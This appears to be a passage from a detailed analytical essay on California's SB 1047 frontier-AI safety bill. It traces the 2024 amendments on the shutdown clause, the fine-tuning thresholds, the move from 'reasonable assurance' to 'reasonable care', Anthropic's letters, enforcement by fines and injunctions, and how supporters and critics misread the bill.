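The drafters of the August amendments also seem to have made a mistake. In the final text, as LegiPlex reproduces it, they put the $10 million condition into the definition of a derivative as well. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was then neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. Most fine-tuning is cheap, so the original developer would not have been responsible for most modified copies, which the drafters surely did not intend. A court could have avoided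 this result by treating the copy as still the original covered model.

### The "kill switch"

From the beginning, SB 1047 required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a covered model. Nobody can do that to published weights, so the definition mattered a great deal to open-weight developers. It changed three times:

| Text | What a full shutdown meant |
|---|---|
| Before June 5 | Stopping the model, its copies and its derivatives on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person" |
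| June 5 | The same, but only on computers held by the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, and not for models released under a standard license |
| June 20 and July 3 | Stopping "any" of these: the training of a covered model; a covered model; all derivatives controlled by a developer |
| August 22 | Stopping "all" of these: the training of a covered model; a covered model controlled by a developer; all derivatives controlled by a developer |

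Mowshowitz had always thought the first version referred to the developer's own copies, and he took the June 5 wording as confirmation. He didn't like the result, which excused open-weight developers from the duty because they couldn't carry it out.

The most prominent complaint about the clause came on August 6, when Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, published *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm ...* in Fortune. She wrote that all models over a certain threshold would need a "kill switch," and that programmers would hesitate to build on software that might be deleted. She predicted that this would "devastate the open-source community." Fortune (2024) reported later that month that Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress who opposed the bill had sided with her.

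Li's claim doesn't fit the June 5 text, which excluded models released under a standard license, but that exclusion was gone by August. In the July 3 text, the words "controlled by a developer" limited only the item about derivatives, and the item before it was simply "a covered model." Andreessen Horowitz's lawyers had pointed this out four days before Li's article and concluded that the duty applied to every covered model, whether or not the developer still controlled it.

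That reading was possible, but the narrower one was better. The July text counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so a model that a student had downloaded was a derivative outside the developer's control. Committee staff had also written that open-source users could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would contain no immutable kill switch. Courts can use such analyses when a law is unclear, as Andreessen Horowitz acknowledged in its letter. Still, the definitions did not rule out treating a copy as a covered model too, and a company deciding whether to publish its weights could reasonably have wanted more certainty than a staff analysis provided.

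The staff created this ambiguity while responding to a complaint from the California Chamber of Commerce that the June 5 exclusions were "unnecessarily difficult to interpret." The committee shortened the exclusions but lost the general limit. On July 1, Wiener told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz that recent amendments had made the point "crystal clear," but his June 5 wording was clearer than the text then in print.

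By August 22 the legislature had amended the bill, and from then on it was wrong to claim that developers had to be able to shut down other people's copies of their models. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Wiener presented the amendments limiting key duties to models "controlled by the developer" as a response to the open-source community. The Andreessen Horowitz letter had identified the missing limit three weeks earlier, but neither Wiener's nor Calvin's explanations show that the letter prompted the change.

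Li's fear of deletion also had some basis in the July text. A court could order a developer to shut down or delete a model that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. The order could cover derivatives only if the developer controlled them. According to Calvin, the August amendments removed the explicit mention of shutdown and deletion as remedies.

Defenders of the bill sometimes claimed too much for the July wording. *Lies and deception*, a newsletter article by Lovely, listed Andreessen Horowitz's argument about the shutdown clause among the firm's false claims, relying on Wiener's explanation of the bill. The argument was weak, but the July definitions gave it some basis. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was more careful. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, his reply to Li, he wrote that "as I understand the latest version," the requirement did not apply to open models once they had left the original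 developer's control.

The shutdown clause probably got more attention than it deserved, because another duty mattered more to anyone who published weights. The July version of the bill required developers to put in place reasonable safeguards to prevent a covered model and its derivatives from causing a critical harm. This duty extended to copies outside the developer's control. If Meta had published a covered model and a stranger had cheaply removed its safety training and used it in a cyberattack, Meta would not have had to shut down the stranger's copy, but the attorney general could have asked whether Meta's safeguards had been reasonable. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, had objected to holding developers responsible in this way for what others do with a model after downloading it.

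The August amendments reduced the problem but did not remove it. They excluded harms that the developer's model had not caused or "materially enabled." Calvin gave the example of an attacker who could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The final text still required developers to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose unreasonable risks, again without limiting this duty to copies they controlled.

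### Startups and academics after June

Mowshowitz wrote in June that it was now "Obvious Nonsense" to claim that the bill would affect academics or small businesses, because it did not apply to anyone spending much less than $100 million on a model. This was right about the June 5 text, but the committee's fine-tuning rule soon made it slightly wrong, since a company that spent $21 million fine-tuning a covered model could become a developer with all the duties that involved. Wiener mentioned this possibility once in his July letter, but elsewhere in it he said without qualification that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train.

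Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Y Combinator and a group of startups were still campaigning against the bill in late June. In August, Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener that the training costs of even early-stage AI startups "routinely exceed" $100 million, citing the fact that many had raised more than that from investors. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of a single model, so a company could raise $100 million, spend it on salaries and several models, and never come near it. The letter does show that "startup" was a poor word for the companies outside the bill, because a young company with enough money could cross the threshold.

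The letter also plainly misread the bill twice. It said at least three existing models already exceeded the bill's threshold, and named Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and, as a likely third, GPT-4. Those models had passed 3 × 10^25 operations in their original training, but the bill applied that number only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The threshold for new models was more than three times higher.

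The firm also wrote that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way." In the July text, however, the main duties fell on the "developer," defined as only someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, so a startup that spent a few thousand dollars adapting an open model would not have had those duties.

In her article, Li conceded that academic models were below the threshold. She argued that universities might cross it if governments invested more in academic AI, but a university would have had to spend over $100 million on computing for one model. She also wrote that the threshold was either a certain amount of computing power or $100 million, when a new model had to exceed both. Her better argument was that researchers and students depend on open-weight models published by large companies. If Meta had stopped publishing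 its best models because of the safeguards duty, academics would have lost access to them even though the law didn't apply to academics' own models. Marcus answered her claim about "little tech" by pointing to the $100 million threshold, but this doesn't address her point about access.

No amendment settled where a developer had to be located to be covered, and even the final definition of "developer" mentioned no place. Wiener said the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill contained no such condition and argued that companies could escape the law by leaving the state. But a commenter on Ball's Hyperdimensional post about the amended bill warned that leaving California might not be enough and "you'd need to leave America."

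Chau recommended Ball's post as a full list of the August changes. In From the New World's *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, he admitted that the bill had "genuinely improved in some ways," above all on criminal liability, but thought the changes should have come in April. He still maintained that researchers who published open models would face fines large enough to bankrupt "any individual or small company." By then, the developer's duties applied only to researchers who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning a covered model or more than $100 million training a new one.

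## From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", 2024

The summer's amendments on scope decided which companies SB 1047 covered. Between February and August, Wiener's bill also set three different standards for how safe a model had to be and how sure of that a company had to be before releasing it. The last standard came with a bigger change, which affected what the state could do to a developer before anyone had been hurt.

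### Three wordings

The February bill excused a developer from most duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. The spring amendments kept this phrase, including the amendment that renamed the safety determination.

On June 5 Wiener replaced it with a requirement that a developer claiming the exemption "provide reasonable assurance" that the model did not have such a capability and would not come close. Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* reproduces the accompanying one-line definition, under which reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty."

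Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption. Its amended text instead required every covered developer's safety and security protocol to provide reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing "an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm." This edit got less attention than the one on June 5, but it shifted the test from a model's capabilities to the risk it posed. A developer could not have claimed the exemption for a model that could explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, because that capability was hazardous. Under the amended text, the developer could meet the requirement if the same model posed little risk, as it might if the company kept it on its own servers behind good safeguards.

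The third wording was part of the package Wiener announced on August 15. The final text, on LegiPlex, refers to the developer's duty to "take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that poses an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Its list of duties before training uses "reasonable care" twice more, for the testing procedure and for any other appropriate precautions.

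Assurance depends on how confident a developer ends up, while care depends on what it does. A company could run every sensible test on a new model and still not understand it well enough to give any assurance. It would have been careful up to release, but releasing a model it understood so poorly might itself be careless.

### How negligence works

"Reasonable care" comes from negligence, the branch of civil law that deals with accidents. California's long-standing general rule, section 1714 of the Civil Code, makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill." Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) cited this rule in their analysis of the bill.

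Someone who sues for negligence has to show a duty, a breach of that duty, causation and damage. In *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz quoted an example from the legal publisher Nolo of a driver who speeds through a stop sign at night with her headlights off. She has a duty to other people on the road to drive carefully, and she breaches it by driving as no ordinarily prudent person would. If she hits a cyclist and breaks the cyclist's leg, and the cyclist would not have been hurt if she had stopped, then her breach caused the injury and the broken leg is the damage.

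A negligence suit requires all four. If the driver runs the same stop sign on an empty road, the police can fine her, but nobody can sue her for negligence, because nobody has lost anything. SB 1047 combined the two approaches. Like traffic law, it specified in advance what developers had to do, and from August it used negligence law's test of whether they had done it well enough.

Deciding whether someone was careless often means comparing what a precaution costs with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on tests that would cut the chance of a $500 million disaster from 3% to 2%. The tests would prevent $5 million in expected harm, more than twice what they cost, so skipping them looks careless. If the tests cut the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, they would prevent $500,000 in expected harm, and a sensible company might spend the money on something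 else.

Law schools teach this comparison as the Hand formula, after the judge who set it out in 1947. The formula is a teaching device, and jurors don't have to calculate anything. They hear evidence, usually including expert testimony, and decide what a reasonable company would have done. Mowshowitz wrote that reasonable care ultimately means "whatever judges and juries decide it means."

Nobody could have supplied reliable numbers for frontier models. In an August 7 letter, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told Wiener that the science of AI safety was in its infancy and that much of the bill set requirements "without a sound evidentiary basis" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). This lack of evidence is a serious problem for any version of the standard. It is a bit less serious for reasonable care, because a jury can compare a company's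 conduct with that of other careful companies without first agreeing on the odds of a catastrophe.

### Did developers have to prove that a model was safe?

Critics complained all year that no developer could meet the standard. Chamber of Progress wrote in April that a positive safety determination appeared "effectively impossible" to achieve (*CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE*, 2024). This was a reasonable criticism of the first wording, and the Senate committee's staff also expected most developers to fall short.

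Critics then described the standard in increasingly strict terms even as it became easier to meet. In June the International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) said that because of the exemption, developers would have to "guarantee that their models cannot be misused." The exemption was optional, and developers did not have to guarantee anything to get it. On August 9 the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) told its members that the bill required a "positive safety determination" before training. Wiener had dropped that name in April, and the committee had removed the mechanism itself in June.

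The most misleading example is a quotation in Chamber of Progress's *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, which says a developer must affirm that its model "does not have a hazardous capability and will not come close to possessing" one. The June 5 text contains those words, but they come immediately after "provide reasonable assurance that a covered model," and leaving out that phrase makes a limited statement about confidence look like an unqualified promise.

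Brookings collected several claims of this kind from opponents, who wrote that developers would have to "prove," "guarantee" or "certify" that no use of a model would cause a catastrophe. One came from a letter by Caltech researchers who opposed the bill and called such confidence "virtually impossible." They were right about the science, as Brookings agreed, but the bill did not require such confidence. When they released their letter, it required reasonable assurance and expressly said that this did not mean certainty.

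The bill's defenders had a weaker case when they treated "reasonable assurance" as a familiar legal standard. Mowshowitz wrote in June that the new definition confirmed a reasonable assurance standard "as understood in other law," but he didn't name the law. The phrase has established uses, mostly outside tort law. Financial auditors give reasonable assurance that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, which US auditing standards describe as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can license a reactor only after finding reasonable assurance that it can run without endangering the public.

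Auditors and nuclear engineers have extensive rules on what evidence is enough for reasonable assurance. AI developers had nothing comparable in 2024, and the bill didn't specify whether courts should borrow from either field. Brookings, which defended the bill, conceded that reasonable assurance was less well established than reasonable care, which has centuries of precedent.

Andreessen Horowitz made the better version of the critics' argument in its August 2 letter, which correctly objected that the definition of reasonable assurance was vague. Its lawyers quoted the definition and pointed out that it only covered what reasonable assurance was not. A company could learn from it that practical certainty wasn't required, but not whether it had to be 60% confident or 98%. A court would eventually have decided, but the firm worried about what developers would do in the meantime.

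Wiener was already describing the bill in terms of conduct. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), his August 11 reply to Lofgren, he wrote that developers who found dangerous capabilities must take "reasonable steps to mitigate them." That is closer to the "reasonable care" wording he announced four days later than to the "reasonable assurance" wording then in the bill.

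After the amendment, several opponents signed NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which still objected that developers would have to provide "reasonable care" that their models "won't create harm." That wording makes sense with "assurance" but not with "care," so the signers seem to have put the new term into the old objection.

### Anthropic's two letters

Brookings thought the claims about proof had probably helped to get "reasonable assurance" removed. Calvin, the sponsor's lawyer, gave different reasons in his overview of the August amendments: models can behave unexpectedly, nobody can foresee every harm, and reasonable care is the most common standard in tort law. The clearest written source for the change is a letter that Anthropic (2024), the AI company that makes Claude, sent to the Assembly's appropriations committee on July 23.

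Anthropic headed the letter "support if amended" and said it did not support the bill as written. It wanted to keep what it called the bill's safety core, under which companies would have a safety plan, tell the public honestly how it worked, and have a reason to make it effective. It objected to the state deciding in advance what counted as an effective plan. It gave "reasonable assurance" as an example of a standard the state could enforce with large penalties even if nothing had gone wrong.

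Anthropic drew mainly on its own experience. It had spent months writing a policy of this kind, which it believed was the first in the industry, and staff found many ambiguities when they applied it to a product launch. The policy was less than a year old. Anthropic argued that a state agency writing binding standards that early might easily choose the wrong ones, which companies would then have to follow.

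Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would write and publish their own plans, and before any harm occurred, the state would mostly enforce honesty about them. If a defect in a plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if a criminal had used the model. In its letter, Anthropic anticipated the objection that nobody sues a laptop maker when a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, which resembles Ball's question about the MacBook. Anthropic answered that developers can train a model to refuse to help, which a laptop can't do, so they have a duty to try.

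The letter contained a detailed list of requests. The table compares the main ones with the amended bill.

| What Anthropic asked for in July | Did the final text include it? |
|---|---|
| Count the quality of a company's protocol when judging "reasonable care" | Yes, along with three related factors |
| Before harm, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophes | Partly: fines required harm or imminent risk, but injunctions could enforce the whole bill |
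| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Remove criminal penalties and the word "perjury" | Yes |
| Remove the rules on uniform pricing | Yes |
| Stop asking developers to specify every test before training | Yes |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly: $10 million, without the percentage |
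| Remove identity checks on large cloud customers | No |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | No |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | No |

Anthropic had proposed the $10 million figure for fine-tuning about three weeks before Wiener announced it. Its version would have let people who modify very expensive models spend more before becoming developers. For a model that cost $200 million, the limit would have been 10% of that cost, or $20 million, instead of $10 million.

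Anthropic (2024) assessed the amended bill in a letter to Newsom on August 21, signed by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He described the new bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs," adding that the company was not certain of this. The letter never asked Newsom to sign the bill, though it could easily be reported as an endorsement. In July, Anthropic had promised its support only if the legislature adopted every amendment.

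Amodei thought the bill's most important benefit would be making companies more honest about safety. Several leading companies had safety plans, but some had none, others had been vague, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its plan or test results. He thought the bill would fix this with "very little downside." He worried mostly about officials overreaching, and he also complained that the bill's supporters had been slow to see how much opposition its unnecessary burdens were creating.

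When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it contrasted that bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts." That description fits the version of SB 1047 that the company criticized in July 2024, but it is hard to reconcile with its August letter, which praised the amended bill for requiring flexible plans and leaving the details to each company.

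### Fines and injunctions before harm

The accompanying change in enforcement mattered more than the new wording. Until August, the attorney general could seek a fine for any violation, even if no one had been hurt. But Senate and Assembly committee staff both described injunctions (court orders to do something or stop doing it) as available only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

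The August amendments more or less swapped the conditions on fines and injunctions. The large fines now required a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that created an imminent threat to public safety, while the bill listed injunctions without any such condition. Amodei warned that the attorney general could still use injunctions to enforce the entire bill "before any harm has occurred."

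Suppose a company spent $200 million on computing power to train a model and skipped half the tests in its own protocol. Under the July text, the attorney general could have sued as soon as he found out and asked for up to $20 million. Under the August text, he could have asked a court to order the tests or to stop the release. He could have asked for the $20 million only if the violation had already hurt someone, damaged someone's property or caused its loss, or put the public in imminent danger.

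Getting the injunction would not have been easy. Calvin explained that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. An attorney general would have needed evidence that skipping the tests was dangerous, and with half the tests missing, that evidence might not have existed.

Brookings understood why this change mattered but described it wrongly in two ways. It wrote that the attorney general could now sue only once critical harm had occurred or was imminent. That leaves out injunctions and sets the bar for fines too high. The clause, which Mowshowitz printed in full, referred to ordinary harm and not to the bill's $500 million disasters, so a single injury could have been enough for a fine. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024), a law firm's summary, correctly described the amendment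 as a limit on civil penalties.

In one respect the legislature limited enforcement more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic wanted the state to act against companies that failed to publish a plan or lied about one, even if no harm resulted. Under the final text, such a company risked an injunction, and existing law on false statements to public agencies covered what it sent to the attorney general. It no longer risked a fine based on its training costs unless something went wrong.

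Supporters of the bill disliked the compromise. Mowshowitz called it "rather scary" to save serious fines until after large harms, and Brookings thought the amendment significantly reduced the bill's power to protect people. They had good reason to object, since the maximum fine for a first violation at the bill's threshold was about $10 million, only 2% of the damage in its definition of a disaster. Courts could award much more in damages, but a company can't pay more than it has, and compensation does little for people who have died.

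Deterrence also depends on a company taking the danger seriously. Anthropic presented it as an advantage that "honest skeptics" could choose, at their own peril, not to guard against risks they didn't believe in. If a skeptical company turned out to be wrong, it might go bankrupt, but its model would also have harmed people who had no say in the decision.

But a state has to know which precautions work if it fines companies before any harm occurs. In 2024 California had no agency with that knowledge, and Anthropic, which had more practice than most companies, was still revising its own plan. An injunction suits this uncertainty better than a fine because a judge can order a missing test without punishing a company for an honest disagreement about which tests matter.

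### What the new wording changed

Negligence law already applied to AI developers, so the phrase "reasonable care" did not create a new kind of responsibility. Wiener told Lawfare (2024) that developers could already be sued and that their existing liability was "profoundly broader" than anything in the bill. Andreessen Horowitz disagreed, arguing that current law limited liability because contracts govern most software, and California courts often refuse negligence claims between parties to a contract when the only loss is financial.

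The firm's argument works for a business customer that loses revenue when a model fails, but it doesn't help much with the disasters SB 1047 describes. The victims of a biological attack would have no contract with the developer, and their injuries would not be merely financial. A cyberattack that froze payments without damaging anything would be a harder case, because courts are wary of negligence claims over lost income even when there is no contract.

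Victims would probably have had more trouble proving causation. If a terrorist used a model to build a weapon, the developer could argue that the terrorist's crime, not its own carelessness, had caused the deaths. Amodei thought the bill usefully clarified this point because it covered harms that a model had "materially enabled," so developers might share responsibility for foreseeable misuse.

Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill added a good deal to existing law. Developers would have had to write protocols, publish them with redactions and pay for annual audits, and the attorney general would have gained clear authority to sue. The bill also listed factors for judging reasonable care, including whether a developer's protocol was "inferior, comparable, or superior" to those of companies with similarly powerful models. A company with an unusually weak protocol would have had to explain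 in court why its competitors had done more, and its own published protocol would have been evidence against it.

The centuries of precedent that Brookings mentioned would have helped companies less than they seem to. Precedent establishes the question a court should ask, but not how many weeks a careful developer spends testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Until a case reached a verdict, companies would have had to guess, much as they would have under "reasonable assurance."

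Auditors would have been the first to judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, before any accident happened. From 2026 they would have had to check whether developers complied with the bill's requirements, including the duty of reasonable care, under binding rules from the Government Operations Agency. Developers would have had to undergo the audit but not to follow the auditor's recommendations. Amodei thought the audit requirement would probably not bring back the kind of enforcement he had objected to, but he worried that its language was ambiguous.

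On balance, the August wording was somewhat less strict for developers than the June wording. Brookings expected less rigor about safety and more legal certainty, and Mowshowitz, who still supported the bill, called the new standard "more relaxed." A developer that had taken every sensible precaution but was still unsure about its model had more to gain from the change than a careless one, which would have failed either test.

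The amendment did not satisfy the bill's opponents in Congress. In an August 19 letter to the speaker of the Assembly, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the changes with "additional flexibility and clarity" but wrote that the bill's underlying approach still had substantial problems.

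## The defenders' guides to SB 1047, 2024

Each round of amendments gave SB 1047's supporters a new text to explain and old criticisms to sort through. Some wrote long guides for people who wanted to know what the bill did without reading it. Mowshowitz wrote the two most detailed, a question-and-answer post in the spring and *Guide to SB 1047* in August. Brookings published a shorter article on September 27, two days before the veto.

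### The spring questions and answers

Mowshowitz collected objections from Twitter, asked for more, and answered them one at a time. He listed what he considered the biggest misconceptions about the bill, and then what he considered its real problems.

One of those problems was the loophole for heavily modified models. Another was how to decide whether a disaster should be blamed on a model. Under the spring text, a capability was hazardous if the harm would be much harder to cause "without access to a covered model." Mowshowitz saw that this could cover ordinary usefulness. For example, a criminal might use a company's model to handle payroll and spend the savings on hiring someone to build a bomb. The model would have made the bomb easier to build, but nobody would call payroll a hazardous capability. He proposed comparing the model with other covered models already known to be safe. If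 one of those could have done the payroll equally well, the new model hadn't made the bomb any easier to build.

Legislators didn't adopt that baseline. The version they sent to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), excluded harms from information that "an ordinary person" could reasonably find in sources "other than a covered model." It did adjust the $500 million damage threshold for inflation, a smaller change he had suggested, but the idea is obvious enough that legislators may not have got it from him.

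He also acknowledged that if safety methods failed to improve, the bill could eventually limit how capable a model anyone could release, and that the limit might be lower for open-weight models. It might also prevent California from passing a better bill, he wrote.

### How the August guide works

Mowshowitz opened the August guide by telling most readers that they could ignore the bill. It would not apply to anyone who spent less than its dollar thresholds on training and fine-tuning, unless they rented out a very large computing cluster. He then summarized everyone else's duties twice, the second time more briefly, and listed what both summaries left out. After that he went through the bill clause by clause, quoting long passages, putting them into plain English and condensing the result.

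In the rest of the guide, he answered thirty objections. He labeled some "false" and others "moot," meaning that an amendment had dealt with them, and he accepted several as reasonable. On the cost of audits, he cited a prediction market, which he admitted was very lightly traded, that gave an 81% chance of an audit being available for under $500,000. He thought it highly unlikely that audits would cost more than 1% of the compute used in training. For a $100 million model, 1% would cover two audits at $500,000 each, so three years of audits at that price would exceed his estimate. The developer's own staff time would be extra, but these sums are still small compared with the cost of the training run.

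He also conceded that the identity checks on cloud customers could have been a separate bill. Ball made a related complaint after the veto in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, writing that this major issue had "barely warranted discussion."

Ball and Mowshowitz did agree that AB 3211, a California proposal on deepfakes and watermarks, was a bad bill. Mowshowitz read it after Ball warned his readers about it. In the guide, Mowshowitz complained that hardly anyone had objected to the bill before Ball did, and he blamed this on the bill's aim, which was to stop deepfakes rather than prevent human extinction.

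### A regulator looking for work

Mowshowitz wrote that Cowen and Ball, among others, had warned that a new regulator will go looking for things to regulate. Ball made this argument in mid-2024 in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*. He assumed that AI would threaten the incomes of well-connected groups such as teachers, doctors and lawyers over the next 10 to 20 years, and that regulators respond to political pressure.

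He then asked readers to imagine working at the Frontier Model Division, the office that SB 1047 would have created. If AI-assisted attacks became common, the FBI and other agencies would handle much of the response. If they didn't, the division's staff would have little to do and would need to defend their budget. Suppose many parents then started replacing public schools with AI tutors. The teachers' unions would complain to legislators, who would turn to the division because it understood frontier models. The division would have no authority over lessons, but it could review the AI company's safety paperwork again and decide that its assurances weren't good enough. A stern letter or a lawsuit might follow, and grateful legislators might give the division more staff and wider powers.

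This story is more believable because it doesn't require anyone to be corrupt. Its last step is the weakest, because wider powers would require a new law, and legislators could pass one whether or not the division existed. One of Ball's readers thought having no agency could turn out worse, since politicians would then write a broader law in the panic after some scandal. Another, who supported the bill, already expected political interference but thought protection against catastrophe was worth it. Ball replied in the comments on Hyperdimensional that Wiener himself seemed to think the bill would have little or no downside.

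The defenders had played down what the division could do. In his spring post, Mowshowitz asked whether the bill created a new agency to regulate AI, answered "No," and then described the new division. He was right that it could not approve or block a model. But developers had to implement its guidance, as he himself explained in Asterisk, and California Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote that the division's duties included reviewing developers' annual certification reports. Ball described it more accurately on a Lawfare podcast as "a new regulator" with jurisdiction over frontier models.

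Other critics exaggerated in the opposite direction, giving the division more power than the bill did. Under the bill, the attorney general would enforce the law and the division would only advise him. From the New World warned of unelected bureaucrats with "broad powers to direct criminal liability," and Midha (2024), at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the division would oversee enforcement.

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed putting the division under a new Board of Frontier Models. The committee's amendments also let the division change how much computing fine-tuning had to use before it created a new covered model, and they set no minimum cost. Ball thought the division could set the threshold low enough to cover almost any model used in education or legal services. He exaggerated when he wrote that it could do so "at will," because the power would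 not have begun until 2027, but he was right that the division could have extended the bill to more models. The August amendments prevented this by adding the $10 million minimum, and they also abolished the division.

### What the Board could do

In the final bill, developers' reports went to the attorney general. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, the Government Operations Agency had to update the computing thresholds, write rules for auditors and issue safety guidance, all subject to the Board's approval. But Mowshowitz and Brookings described the Board as issuing the guidance itself.

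Mowshowitz declared the worry about overregulation moot and wrote, "RIP Frontier Model Division." That was premature, since a year later staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection still described the Board as "a new state agency." The governor would have chosen five of its nine members, subject to Senate confirmation. The California Legislature required members to be free of outside influence and forbade them to take instructions, but it also let their appointers dismiss them at any time. A member appointed by the governor who wanted to keep the seat would have had a good reason to follow the governor's wishes, which is the kind of pressure Ball had in mind.

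Still, his imaginary official would have had much less power. Developers had to "consider" the state's guidance, along with federal guidance and industry practice, but they didn't have to follow it. No official could lower the dollar thresholds. The August amendments gave Ball most of what he had told a reader of Hyperdimensional he wanted. He had said that narrow interventions were best left to the attorney general or other law enforcement, and he had objected to a staff whose only job was regulating advanced AI.

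Mowshowitz acknowledged that they also had a drawback. He thought the government badly needed people who understood frontier models, and he listed the loss of the division among the reasons to think the bill had become too weak. A reader of the guide asked whether it was really better for the government to go without that expertise. The attorney general would have received the safety reports with no guarantee of having anyone who could evaluate them.

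### A bet about misinformation

Readers continued the argument on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI risk. One skeptic imagined Newsom seeing an offensive AI-generated image on X and telling the attorney general to shut down Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. If the attorney general objected that the law covered only catastrophes, the skeptic argued, Newsom could point to its clause on "other grave harms to public safety and security."

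However, the clause also requires these harms to be "of comparable severity" to the others on the list, meaning mass casualties or $500 million of damage from specific causes. A misleading picture would rarely cause that much harm. A defender of the guide was confident that the courts would recognize this and offered to bet on it.

The skeptic instead offered to bet that, if the bill became law and survived in court, the Board would eventually issue guidance on "misinformation," "deceptive imagery" or something else with no clear connection to weapons or hacking. The defender replied that this was a much weaker claim, because nonbinding guidance is very different from a judge holding a company liable, but the skeptic pointed out that the defender hadn't taken the bet.

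Both had a point. The skeptic's worry had shrunk from a governor shutting down a chatbot to officials publishing advice. But advice about misinformation from a body set up to prevent mass casualties would have been the kind of expansion Ball predicted. Cautious companies might have followed it anyway, since a court could have considered it when deciding what reasonable care required, but the veto meant this was never tested. The next year, legislators took a similar worry seriously and removed from SB 53 the attorney general's power to adjust definitions by regulation. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this among the changes made to address opponents' concerns.

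### Mistakes in the August guide

Mowshowitz was usually careful in his clause-by-clause reading and less careful in his summaries and answers. He called SB 1047 a transparency bill "at heart," although Section 22603(c) prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. He left this prohibition out of both summaries and gave it one line in the clause-by-clause reading, where he wrote "should not" instead of the bill's "shall not."

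He also wrote that a developer with an adequate safety protocol could violate the law only by failing to take reasonable care or to follow its own procedures. But a careful company could have broken the law by missing the 72-hour deadline for reporting a safety incident. The ban on release depended on the risk a model posed and didn't mention the developer's care, though a court might have read the two together.

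Like Brookings, he wrongly said in his short version that fines applied only in cases of critical harm, although he quoted the actual clause further down.

In one answer, he assured developers that they would be responsible only for harm that a hacker "could not have done anyway using other means." The bill's exclusion was narrower, because it covered only information available to an ordinary person. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that ordinary people can't write computer viruses. The exclusion might therefore not have covered a model that wrote one, even though many programmers could write one too. In the spring, Mowshowitz had worried about what the bill compared a model with, but by August he no longer listed the comparison as a fault.

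He kept up with the amendments better than most of the bill's critics did, but he didn't always mention that he had changed his mind. In the spring he called the "similar performance" clause "a highly reasonable rule," and in June he was sorry to see it go. In August he wrote that people had "rightfully lambasted" an early version for relying on capabilities, which seems to refer to the same clause. He also wrongly remembered that the bill had relied on computing power alone at first and added capabilities later.

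Mowshowitz sympathized with confused readers but not with Andreessen Horowitz and Meta, which he accused of leading a "deeply dishonest campaign" and knowingly spreading false information. Some of the claims were false, as the firm's letter to Wiener shows, but he gave no evidence that anyone knew they were false. He wrote that people who thought open-weight models couldn't meet the shutdown requirement were "either misinformed or lying," although the wording that settled the question had only just been added to the bill. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten accused supporters of dishonesty too, calling it "very disingenuous" to claim that the bill affected only the biggest companies.

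At the end of the guide, Mowshowitz gave three good reasons to oppose the bill: not believing in catastrophic harm, rejecting nearly all regulation on principle, or wanting AI companies to proceed even when they were negligent. Ball fits none of these very well. He had supported reporting requirements, and his argument about political pressure didn't depend on excusing negligence. Mowshowitz did allow that someone might estimate the costs and benefits differently.

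### Brookings and the intended readers

The Brookings article urged Newsom to base his decision on the bill's text and likely consequences. It compares four claims about the bill with the text, covering proof of safety, perjury, the "kill switch" and the size of the companies covered. It acknowledges that the May version let someone modify another company's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. It also acknowledges that the shutdown wording was ambiguous when Li criticized it, so one of the four claims it calls "misrepresentations" may not have been one.

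Brookings was also unfair to list as a misunderstanding Andreessen Horowitz's complaint that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs", because the firm wrote that before Wiener added the dollar threshold for fine-tuning. Brookings also suggested that the bill mostly clarified existing law and didn't create burdensome new standards, but then listed requirements for annual audits, public safety plans and a shutdown capability.

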